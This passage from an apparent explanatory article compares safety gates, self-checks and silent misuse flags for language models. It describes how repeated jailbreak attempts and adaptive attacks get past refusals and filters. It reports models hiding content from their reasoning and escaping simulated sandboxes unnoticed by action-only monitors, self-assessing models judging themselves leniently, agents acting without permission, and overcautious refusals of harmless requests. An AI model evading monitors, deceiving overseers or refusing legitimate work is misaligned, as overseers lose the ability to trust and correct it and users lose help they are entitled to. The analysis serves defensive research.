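$$1-(1-0.097)^{10}\approx 0.64 \text{ on Qwen}, \qquad 1-(1-0.04)^{10}\approx 0.34 \text{ on Llama}.$$

The observed rates were 45.0 and 11.7 per cent. The main reason is probably that requests differ in difficulty, while the formula treats the average as if it applied to each one. Suppose half of the behaviours had a 19.4 per cent chance per try on Qwen and the other half had none. The average would still be 9.7 per cent, but ten tries would succeed on only

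$$0.5\times\big(1-(1-0.194)^{10}\big)\approx 0.44$$

of the behaviours, close to what happened. On Llama, a one-in-three chance on 12 per cent of the behaviours and none on the rest would give an average of 4 per cent and a ten-try rate of 11.8. These splits are invented, and others would fit as well.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in jailbreaks of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models. For each prompt, the chance of at least one success rose as the formula predicts. The average over all prompts rose much more slowly because a few very resistant prompts held it down.

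The tries in Bayoumi's test were also not independent. They formed one conversation, and an attacker that repeats a failed idea gains little from the extra turn. The 9.7 per cent is only an approximation of $p$, because it comes from HarmBench's prompts, while the attacker wrote its own. Across the study, the attacker's first tries succeeded at rates within 7 points of the static rates. Lowering or raising Qwen's $p$ by 7 points changes the prediction from 64 per cent to 24 or 84 per cent, so the prediction is rough.

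The formula can greatly overestimate an attacker's chance of success over many tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7 per cent of the time on one try, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within a hundred. The formula gives 38 per cent for ten tries, which is fairly close, but 99 per cent for a hundred.

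A better forecast lets the chance of success vary between requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $N$, the share of requests that survive $N$ tries is then roughly

$$1-\text{ASR}_N\approx C\,N^{-\alpha},$$

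where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the attack, the model and the judge. Every tenfold increase in tries divides the surviving share by the same factor. In the Gray Swan figures, that share fell from 66.4 to 37 per cent between ten and a hundred tries, a factor of 1.8. If the pattern continued, about 21 per cent would survive a thousand. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 tries per request to predict success at 1,000, and were off by 1.7 points on average, against 12.0 for a simpler method.

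A rate below the formula's prediction should therefore give a developer little reassurance. It means that the attacker fails on some requests even after many tries but succeeds quickly on the vulnerable ones. In the invented split for Qwen, ten tries succeed on 88 per cent of the vulnerable half.

The attacker may not need to reword the request. Language models normally choose their tokens partly at random, so the same request can draw a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, and none succeeded on a single try. When they sampled 100 replies to each of the same requests, the stricter of their judges found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests. A gate whose verdict varies from run to run has the same weakness, unless the software stores the first verdict and reuses it.

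### Stronger attackers and newer models

Ten tries by a small model is a mild attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used far more time and computing power to attack 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including added instructions, special training and filters. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported rates near zero. Against marking untrusted text, one of the input defences in Bayoumi's design, the success rate of prompt injection rose from about 1 per cent in a static test to more than 95 per cent.

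More than 500 people competed to break the defences. They collectively broke them in every one of a selected set of cases, while an automated attack succeeded in 69 per cent of those cases. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automatic judge do not explain the high rates.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so their 90 per cent figure can't be used to predict what a criminal with one account would achieve. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Bayoumi's design has a model reread its own reply, which none of the 12 defences did. However, Brown and colleagues optimised strings against both the answerer and the checker, and their results suggest that such a check would also weaken under attack.

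Newer models resist repeated attacks much better than Bayoumi's two, even without an added self-check. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2 per cent of the time on the two models tested with them. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 8.5 per cent of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0 per cent to Fable 5 and 8.8 per cent to Fable 5.1. Most successes came in the first step or two, as expected if the easiest requests succeed first. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording, with no feedback from the model, succeeded 7.6 per cent of the time.

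*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, reports a similar rise for AI agents, on models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Attack success was 0 to 1 per cent on the first turn and 8.3 to 19.0 per cent over 15 rounds. If each of 15 independent tries had a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 14 per cent of the time, or less often if the success rate varied between requests. The 19.0 per cent figure therefore suggests that the attackers improved over the rounds, unlike the small attacker in Bayoumi's test, though first-turn rates this low are hard to measure precisely.

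Repeated tries also multiply the judge's mistakes. Bayoumi and colleagues relied on one classifier, and they argue that its errors do not affect their comparisons because it judged every condition. That works for comparing two defences with similar numbers of replies, but less well for comparing one try with ten. If a judge wrongly called 1 per cent of harmless replies harmful, ten such replies would produce at least one false success

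$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 9.6\%$$

of the time. That exceeds the whole 7.7-point rise on Llama with the layered design, though it could not account for the 35.3 points on Qwen. The error rate here is hypothetical, but judges do disagree widely. In Nguyen's tests of requests translated into less common languages, a judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0 per cent as successes, and one that assessed the content counted 2.7. Franco required four of five judging models to agree, and for one attack on Opus 4.8 they confirmed only 15.5 per cent of the successes that the first judge had reported.

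The limit of ten tries, by contrast, makes the measured rates too low. Bayoumi and colleagues took about four minutes to attack one behaviour on a single consumer graphics card, so an attacker with the same equipment could try many more times unless the service limits attempts.

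## Does reasoning about the policy first make the verdict more reliable?

If an attacker can try many times, a gate needs a checker that is rarely wrong on any one try. Unlike a checker that answers in one word, a checker that reasons first can write out what the user wants, which rule might apply and whether the request breaks it, then use that as context for its verdict. The evidence from prompting alone is mixed. Reasoning first helped models judge the spa-booking errands, but SelfDefend's intent prompt beat the direct prompt only on GPT-3.5.

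Written reasoning also gives a developer more to verify: whether the verdict is right, whether the answer follows the verdict, and whether the stated reason produced the verdict. In the email example, a model could rightly refuse the thief while citing a rule that had no influence on its decision. Studies of reasoning as a defence mostly measure whether the final reply is safe, so they cannot show whether the stated reason was the real one.

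### Training a model to recall its policy

In December 2024, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a method of training a model to recall the safety policy and reason about it before answering. OpenAI started with a model trained only to be helpful and put the relevant policy text in its prompts. The model answered a range of requests, citing the policy in its reasoning, and a grading model, also given the policy, selected the good examples. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on these examples, so that it learned to produce the reasoning from memory. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for answers that a grader with the policy rated highly. This grader did not see the reasoning, because rewarding it might have taught the model to write reasoning that only looked good.

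OpenAI reported that its o-series models, which it trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI shifted the emphasis from whether to refuse a request to what the model could safely say in reply.

This kind of training doesn't create a gate, because no outside code enforces the model's decision.

### Drafting the answer before judging it

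*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the model reason about its own planned answer instead of the request alone. The method is called Answer-Then-Check, and its training data is called ReSA. A jailbreak can disguise a request, but an answer useful to the attacker has to contain the harmful content. Suppose the thief asks for a scene in a novel where a character gets into somebody's email. The request is about fiction, but a summary of the planned scene would list what the character does, and checking that summary can reveal that the same steps would work outside the novel. The *HARC* study found something similar inside models: with some jailbreaks, the signal for harmfulness came back once the model was writing its answer. Checking a draft doesn't help when the owner and the thief send the same words, because the model would plan the same answer for both.

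The trained model first summarizes its intended answer in one to five sentences, even if that answer is harmful. It then compares the summary with the safety policy. Finally, it writes either the full answer or a fixed refusal. The user sees only this last part.

Cao and colleagues built 80,426 examples to teach the procedure. An uncensored model wrote the harmful answers, because most models refuse to. Other models condensed the answers into summaries and wrote the policy analyses. More than half of the requests were harmless, and 29,072 of these were worded like jailbreaks, which should discourage a model from refusing a request just because its wording is odd.

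Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on this data. They sent the models a public set of harmful requests, both plainly and in seven sets of jailbreaks, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies. Averaged over all eight conditions, the share of harmful replies fell from 49.9 to 9.5 per cent on Llama and from 68.7 to 10.5 per cent on Qwen. An adaptive attacker that rewrote its prompt after each reply succeeded more often, on 74 per cent of requests to the original Llama and 30 per cent after the training. With a different judge, that last figure was only 10 per cent.

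Adding reinforcement learning reduced the averages to 0.7 per cent on Llama and 1.6 on Qwen, and the adaptive attacker's success to below 4 per cent on both. Llama Guard also supplied the rewards, so the models could have learned to satisfy that judge, but two other judges also scored them above 97 out of 100. It is less clear that the gains came from judging drafts, because the models earned a reward when the summary itself was safe, and a safe summary leaves nothing for the check to catch. These models may make much of the decision while writing the draft, before the check.

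Another comparison gives better evidence for the drafting step. Cao and colleagues trained one model on 262,000 ordinary examples from a public collection, and another on 63,000 examples from the same source with a draft and a check added. The second model resisted several kinds of jailbreak better, despite training on fewer examples.

Cao and colleagues compare training with prompting and conclude that prompting alone is not enough. The table gives average results on two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests.

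| Model or method | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with a safety-first prompt | 21.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.7% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with a safety-first prompt | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.0% | 26.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.8% | 9.5% |
| Cao's version of deliberative alignment | 10.0% | 7.6% |
| ReSA | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| ReSA with reinforcement learning | 0.8% | 2.7% |

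The safety-first prompt removed roughly two-thirds of the harmful replies from both models. It had little downside for GPT-4.1 but nearly tripled needless refusals on DeepSeek-V3. ReSA did better on both measures, though the comparison favours it because its training data contained thousands of jailbreaks of the same two kinds. The prompt also told models to put safety above helpfulness rather than to draft an answer and check it, so a prompt that asked for a draft might have come closer to ReSA. ReSA did hold up against an attack that was missing from its training data. The attack's success rate on Llama fell from 58 to 15 per cent before any reinforcement learning.

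The table also includes an outside test of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's o-series models. It gave harmful replies about twice as often as the model that Cao and colleagues trained with their own version of deliberative alignment. The test itself may explain part of the difference, because the researchers had optimised one of the two jailbreak sets against another OpenAI model.

In a smaller test by Cao and colleagues, training on 500 examples reduced Qwen's harmful replies from 51 to 11 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the full dataset. Five hundred examples cannot teach much policy, so the model probably knew most of what it needed already, and the training taught it to act on that knowledge, as the recognition–action gap would suggest. Cao and colleagues instead think prompting falls short because untrained models don't know safety policies well enough.

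On Llama, ReSA reduced refusals of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts from 6.4 to 2.8 per cent, whereas most defences increase them. With reinforcement learning, the figure fell to 0.8 per cent. But on Qwen, the same training made the model refuse more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, which novelists sometimes write. Refusals of these requests rose from 0.8 to 11.2 per cent, an increase obscured by the averages.

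The trained Qwen took a third longer to answer maths problems, and both models scored two to three points lower on average in tests of maths, coding and general knowledge. A variant that skips the draft for ordinary questions ran almost as fast as the original model. Like the risk gate in Bayoumi's first design, it has to classify questions as ordinary without a check, but this did not make it noticeably less safe in Cao's tests.

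A model that has reasoned about its answer can also do more than block or allow. Cao and colleagues added 524 examples in which the right response to a request about self-harm was a supportive reply. Two judging models rated the resulting replies above a flat refusal in 88 to 95 per cent of cases. A gate that can only substitute a stock refusal would have discarded those replies.

### Imagining an attack before answering

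*Chain-of-Thought Driven Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation for Robust Language Models*, by Rashid, Dasu and colleagues from Pennsylvania State University and Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, presents a method called ASE. It adds two steps before the model's reply and uses neither training nor a verdict. The software first asks the model for three hypothetical scenarios in which the user's question could be part of an attack. It then asks for a defence against each scenario, and finally for a careful answer to the original question. Rashid and colleagues intend the exercise to make the model cautious even when none of the scenarios matches the attacker's real plan.

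On a public collection of jailbreaks, ASE reduced the rate of unsafe replies from 62.4 to 3.2 per cent on Llama 3.3 and from 79.5 to 6.0 on Gemma 2. The rate started lower on GPT-4o, where it fell from 6.3 to 0.7 per cent, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it fell from 10.5 to 2.2. The researchers ran each experiment only once. A simpler prompt that asks the model to analyse the user's intention was nearly as safe, with 1.0 per cent of replies unsafe on GPT-4o and 3.4 on Claude.

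The larger difference was in tone. One-sentence refusals fell from 88.3 to 10.9 per cent of GPT-4o's replies and from 71.4 to 4.0 per cent of Claude's. ASE usually replaced them with longer refusals that explained the problem and offered other help. These are more pleasant to read, but a user with a legitimate reason to ask still doesn't get the answer.

Rashid and colleagues tested usefulness with exam questions and news summaries, which give an overcautious model little to refuse. Scores on the exam questions even rose by one to five points. The question from the locked-out owner of the email account would be a harder test, because a model that must first generate ways the question could serve an attack will easily produce one in which a thief is asking.

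### Is the stated reason the real one?

Models that give an explicit verdict usually act on it, as in Chu's translation test, although computer-use agents often went ahead despite their own verdicts. It is harder to show that a model's written reasons produced its verdict.

Cao and colleagues made their training data by starting with the verdict and having a model argue for it. For each harmful request, they gave the model the relevant rule and had it explain how the draft broke that rule. For each harmless request, they had it explain why the draft broke none. A model trained on these examples might learn to reason its way to a verdict, or it might learn to write an argument for a verdict it has already reached, and the text would be the same either way.

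Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested whether models can describe their own behaviour correctly. They ran a model several times on a prompt, changed the prompt and ran it again. In a separate query, they asked the model whether the change would affect its answer. High raw scores can be misleading here. If a model changes its answer in only 5 per cent of cases, it can score 0.95 by always predicting no change. The researchers therefore subtracted the score $b$ of a simple predictor that knows only how the model behaves overall:

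$$\text{skill}=s-b,$$

where $s$ is the model's own score. Averaged over nine kinds of question, the best of 18 models had a skill of 0.147. Zero would mean that its self-reports were no better than the simple predictor.

In one example, the researchers added a short false statement to a school maths problem. GPT-5.5's answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's did in all ten. Both models predicted that their answers would stay the same.

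Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake on a problem with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. It ignored the instruction in all five runs, but named it when asked which part of the prompt had most affected its answer. Removing the instruction did not change the answer, although removing the request for an answer in hours changed it every time. A self-check might likewise cite a policy clause that had no effect on its verdict.

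Zeng and colleagues also ran an experiment that is much like maintaining a policy check. A model rated chatbot replies using written criteria, some of which conflicted. Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote the criteria to make the ratings match human ones, using either the results, with examples of right and wrong ratings, or the rating model's own account of how it had decided. For every rating model without special training, the account was less useful than the results. Zeng and colleagues found that these models cited conflicts between criteria that had not affected their ratings, so Opus fixed the wrong problem. A developer revising a policy prompt should therefore start from a list of misses and false alarms and treat the checker's explanations as guesses to test.

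Training made the self-reports more accurate, but the models may not have gained any insight into their own workings. In one comparison, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, though another pair of models did show an advantage in predicting themselves. An explanation of why a model refused can also help an attacker plan the next attempt, which is a reason to log a checker's explanation without showing it to the user.

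These questions were in a separate query, so the results apply most directly when a developer asks a checker afterwards why it flagged something. Reasoning written before the verdict could be more trustworthy, because the verdict can depend on it. How much the verdict does depend on it is part of what researchers call monitorability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that written reasoning was a promising but possibly fragile source of such evidence.

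In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. Deciding whether a request breaks a rule often takes less work than a 40-minute maths problem, so such a model may not need its written analysis to reach a verdict.

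AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A policy analysis may be only a few paragraphs long, so that difficulty might not arise. In an earlier test by OpenAI, no frontier model followed instructions about its reasoning more than 15.4 per cent of the time. AISI's finding covers only models that were explicitly told to omit content, and AISI gives no figure for how often models do so in ordinary use.

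Even so, OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model, a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about $0.36\times0.45\approx16$ per cent of all runs.

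A developer can test a checker's stated reasons the way Zeng and colleagues tested self-reports. If the checker's stated reason for blocking the email request is that the user never claimed to own the account, the developer can add that claim and rerun the check several times. If the verdict stays the same, the missing claim probably did not determine it.

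## Should a verdict block the answer or only raise a flag?

Since June 2026, Anthropic has had its newest Claude models judge their own conversations for misuse. The judgement comes after the reply and blocks nothing. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain how the method works and how much it catches in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. Anthropic has found serious abuse through these judgements, but a gate with the same error rates would turn away far more honest users than attackers.

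### An assessment after every reply

After each reply, the software adds a short instruction for Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude responds with a compact assessment that states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, the priority for human review, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. The user sees neither the instruction nor the assessment, and the software leaves both out of later turns.

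新智元's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one of Anthropic's examples. A user who claims to be running a company security exercise asks for a script that encrypts a folder, and Claude writes it. The user then asks for the script to delete the original files, leave a ransom note and spread across the network, and Claude adds those features. When Claude assesses the conversation, it classes it as ransomware, records that it did not refuse and assigns the top priority of 10. In another example, Claude refuses but still flags the conversation, with a priority of 5.

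A single flag is not a finding against anyone. According to APPSO's *Fable 5.5测试曝光，Claude每次回答后，还会执行一条你看不到的指令* (2026), Anthropic pools the flags by organisation and sends repeated high-priority ones to its safety team. A separate classifier may then check a conversation against the full policy before people decide whether to ban an account or report it to the authorities. Other classifiers do the blocking in real time.

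The method adds less than 2 per cent to the computing required because Claude has already processed the conversation. As a model reads, it computes intermediate results for every token, and the software keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. Claude therefore only has to read the new instruction and write about ten tokens on average, since most conversations need only a "false". A separate classifier would have to read everything from the beginning, usually with a long policy as well. Some separate classifiers take up nearly a quarter of a system's computing, according to AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

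The instruction can be short because Anthropic trained Claude on the policy beforehand. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full policy and wrote example assessments of violations and of harmless requests that resemble them, such as a student's exam question about security flaws. Claude learned to imitate these assessments. In many of the training conversations, Claude had complied with a harmful request, so Anthropic trained it on the assessment but not the reply. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for correct flags and categories, for recording refusals accurately, and for assigning priorities close to the stronger model's. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that includes Self-Guard, which trained Vicuna to tag its own replies.

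### What the 78 per cent measures

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. These figures measure agreement with another model's judgement, so a harmful conversation that both models missed does not lower Claude's score, and one that only Claude flagged counts as a false alarm.

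The classifier's mistakes can matter a great deal when misuse is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches all of those but also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. About half of its flags would then be wrong, and Claude would score higher by repeating those mistakes. Claude also learned the task from another Anthropic model, so it may share that model's blind spots. If the classifier has the same blind spots, they won't show up in the 78 per cent figure.

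Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as Claude does, because the model that holds the conversation also judges it. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16 per cent of violations at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the next two caught 44 and 53 per cent, and the largest caught 96 per cent. (Fable 5's 78 per cent came from a sample of real traffic, so it may not be comparable.) When Anthropic removed examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from Claude's training, detection of those harms hardly fell, which suggests that Claude was using a general understanding of harm and not just a learned list.

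The most persuasive evidence is what the flags uncovered. More than half of the offending organisations they identified had not set off any other safeguard in the previous month. One customer had more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, flags led to a group using Claude Code to automate scams in which the fraudster first wins the victim's trust. About a third of the flags fell outside Anthropic's existing categories, including attempts to extract Claude's reasoning and cases in which Claude, working as an agent, had acted without the user's permission.

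These successes don't show how much misuse the assessments miss. According to 新智元, the researchers acknowledge that a model may judge its own recent actions leniently, and may even collude with itself, since the same model writes the reply and the assessment. A model that learned to deceive people in its replies could also do so in its reports. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, adds that a jailbreak is still in the context when Claude assesses the conversation. The method therefore depends on Claude no longer accepting the attacker's framing once it is asked for an assessment. One advantage of a silent flag is that the attacker cannot easily find out whether manipulating the assessment worked.

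### Why most flags could be wrong

Because nearly all conversations are harmless, even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can make most flags wrong. If one in 1,000 conversations is harmful and the classifier's judgement is correct, then among a million conversations Claude would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 7 per cent of its flags would be right.

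In general, if $\pi$ is the harmful share, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$q=\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}.$$

With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the result depends heavily on how common misuse is:

| Harmful conversations | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
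| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

Anthropic can change these proportions by moving the threshold. Suppose there are a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. A strict threshold that caught half of the harmful conversations, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, would produce 500 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about a third of the flags would be correct. A looser threshold that caught 90 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, would produce 900 correct flags and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent would be correct. These figures are invented, but catching the last few harmful conversations does tend to produce many more false alarms.

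When misuse is very rare, even a strict search can produce only false alarms. If one conversation in ten million is harmful, a million conversations will usually contain no harmful ones, but the stricter threshold would still flag about 1,000. Reviewers could read and dismiss those conversations without the users noticing, whereas a gate would have stopped them all.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. If all of Claude's false alarms came from the 5 per cent of conversations that deal with subjects such as security or medicine, a 1 per cent rate overall would mean a 20 per cent rate in those conversations. The locked-out owner of the email account would be among the users affected. Bayoumi's layered defence had a similar rate, refusing a fifth to a quarter of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts.

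### The same verdict as a gate and as a flag

Anthropic compared blocking with silent flagging on 24 forbidden tasks. When the software blocked a conversation as soon as Claude flagged it, the attack success rate fell only from 79 to 54 per cent, or from 19 tasks to 13. When the assessment ran silently, Claude flagged 21 of the 24 transcripts. Anthropic's explanation is that a block shows attackers which message caused the problem, so they can reword it and continue.

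The two results measure different things, since the silent flags did not themselves stop any of the attacks. But repeated tries do affect gates and flags differently. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts, each with an independent 78 per cent chance of detection. With a gate, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.78^{10}\approx 0.92.$$

With silent flags, the same ten attempts would leave about eight flags on the attacker's record. This advantage disappears if the attacker uses only wording that Claude doesn't recognise.

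Pooling an organisation's flags also makes up for many of the false alarms. If 1 per cent of harmless conversations were wrongly flagged, an honest organisation with 200 conversations a day would collect about two flags a day, whereas one with 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations would collect about 79. If the errors were independent, the honest organisation would reach ten flags on only about one day in 25,000. In practice they are not independent, because a security company's ordinary work resembles an attack every day. For such customers, Anthropic can add the authorised research targets to the instruction. According to AI寒武纪, Claude then lets work on those targets pass and still flags attacks on others.

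A gate has to make its decision on one conversation. Let $h$ be the harm that blocking a harmful conversation prevents and $c$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking flagged conversations does more good than harm only if

$$q\,h>(1-q)\,c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{h}{c}>\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

When 7 per cent of flags are correct, blocking causes about 13 needless refusals for each harmful answer it stops, so it is justified only if preventing one harmful answer outweighs that many refusals. This assumes that a blocked attacker gives up. In Anthropic's test, blocking removed only about a third of the successful attacks, and at that rate there would be about 40 needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

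Attackers may also turn to another model, and blocking a request prevents little harm if that model readily answers it. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, report that the leading open-weight model gave forbidden answers to 44 per cent of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent and the best two stayed under 1 per cent. They also point out that most people who ask for security help are defenders, and they count refusing a legitimate request as a failure of the model.

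A flag, on the other hand, comes too late to prevent harm from the answer itself. In the ransomware example, the user has the finished script before anyone reads the assessment. Anthropic pools the flags at night, and an investigation takes longer. A flag can still prevent most of the harm when an operation needs thousands of answers, as with the scams, but it doesn't help the owner of the email account if the thief needed only one answer and used it within minutes.

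Flags also burden honest users, though less obviously than refusals do. A flag can start an investigation, and users cannot see or challenge what Claude wrote about them. Some complained when they learned of the assessments, and one called the assessments themselves an abuse. Investigators also need stored conversations, while a gate can work without storing them. Anthropic does not run self-assessment for customers whose contracts forbid it from retaining their data. It has a separate product for them in public beta. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that this product flags misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

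### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 also has gates, and users complained about them as soon as Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, the day after the release, the question "What is protein?" moved a user to a less capable model. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes an immunologist who complained that the word "cancer" triggered the biology filter, and another person who reported that Fable would not help edit a security architect's résumé. These individual complaints don't establish a false-alarm rate. They also concern separate, smaller classifiers rather than Claude's assessment of its own conversations, though both were running on the same model.

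Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its cybersecurity classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. In biology it blocked almost every query, because it believed that the model could help somebody develop a biological weapon in ways they could not find elsewhere. A flag the next morning could be useless against harm on that scale, and $h$ is so large that blocking can be worthwhile even if nearly every blocked user is honest.

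The case for the cybersecurity margin is weaker. In June, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. By Anthropic's own account, then, the classifier inconveniences honest programmers to block something attackers could easily get from other models. The US government had restricted access to Fable 5 after learning of the bypass, so Anthropic had more to consider than the harm from that one technique.

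Better classifiers can flag fewer harmless requests without simply letting more harm through. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with expert advice, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to another model by about 85 per cent in its tests. It also states that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no detection rate, so it is unclear whether the change let through a larger number of harmful requests.

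A third option is to make the answer subtly worse without telling the user. Anthropic planned to do this at launch to people who seemed to be developing rival frontier models. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers, and Anthropic reversed the decision within days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. The same reasoning favours silent flags over gates. But a flag leaves the answer intact, whereas the hidden downgrade could spoil an honest researcher's work without giving them any reason to look for the problem. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

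### Between blocking and answering

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the software usually sends it to a less capable Claude model and tells the user. This lowers $c$, the harm done by a false alarm, because somebody asking about protein still gets a good explanation. Rerouting protects against misuse only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic judges that Opus 5 cannot help a malicious user with advanced biology as much as Fable 5 can. Rerouting would make no difference to the email account, because a weaker model may know just as well how people break into one. It also fails professional biologists, whose questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design go to the weaker model because they require the abilities that Anthropic is withholding.

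A safer partial answer, such as a link to the email provider's recovery page, can work where an answer from a weaker model would not. For conversations about self-harm, Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, to train Claude to respond with more nuance instead of refusing. If a false alarm leads to a partial answer, the user loses some detail but still gets some help, so the developer can set a lower threshold. The answering model has to write the partial answer, so the gate must send it an instruction along with the verdict.

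The model can also ask a question before deciding. This works best when the user is honest and the danger is accidental. In the spa errand, for example, the agent could tell the colleague that the client is pregnant and ask whether to go ahead. Asking is much less useful when the user is lying, because a thief will say yes if the model asks whether the email account is theirs. It is more useful to ask whether the user still has the recovery phone or a backup code. The model can then direct an honest owner to the right recovery option, and the provider will check that the person has the phone or code.

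## Is a separate checker safer than the model judging itself?

A model that judges its own conversation can use everything it understood when it wrote the answer, but wording that misled it then may also mislead it when it judges. A separate guard model was trained differently and did not write the answer, so it may notice what the answering model overlooked. But it is usually smaller and may not understand a request that the answering model follows easily. A third option is to look for signs of harm in the numbers the answering model computes as it reads, without asking any model for a verdict.

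The choice depends on how often each checker misses a harmful request, and on whether it misses the same ones as the answering model.

### Guard models

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained further on texts labelled safe or unsafe under a list of harms such as violence and hate speech. It learned what counts as harmful from those examples, so a developer with unusual rules may have to train it again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes a developer's written policy along with the text and reasons about whether the text breaks that policy. The developer can change a rule by editing the policy. Fan and colleagues, for example, gave the smaller version of this model a policy on risks to older people.

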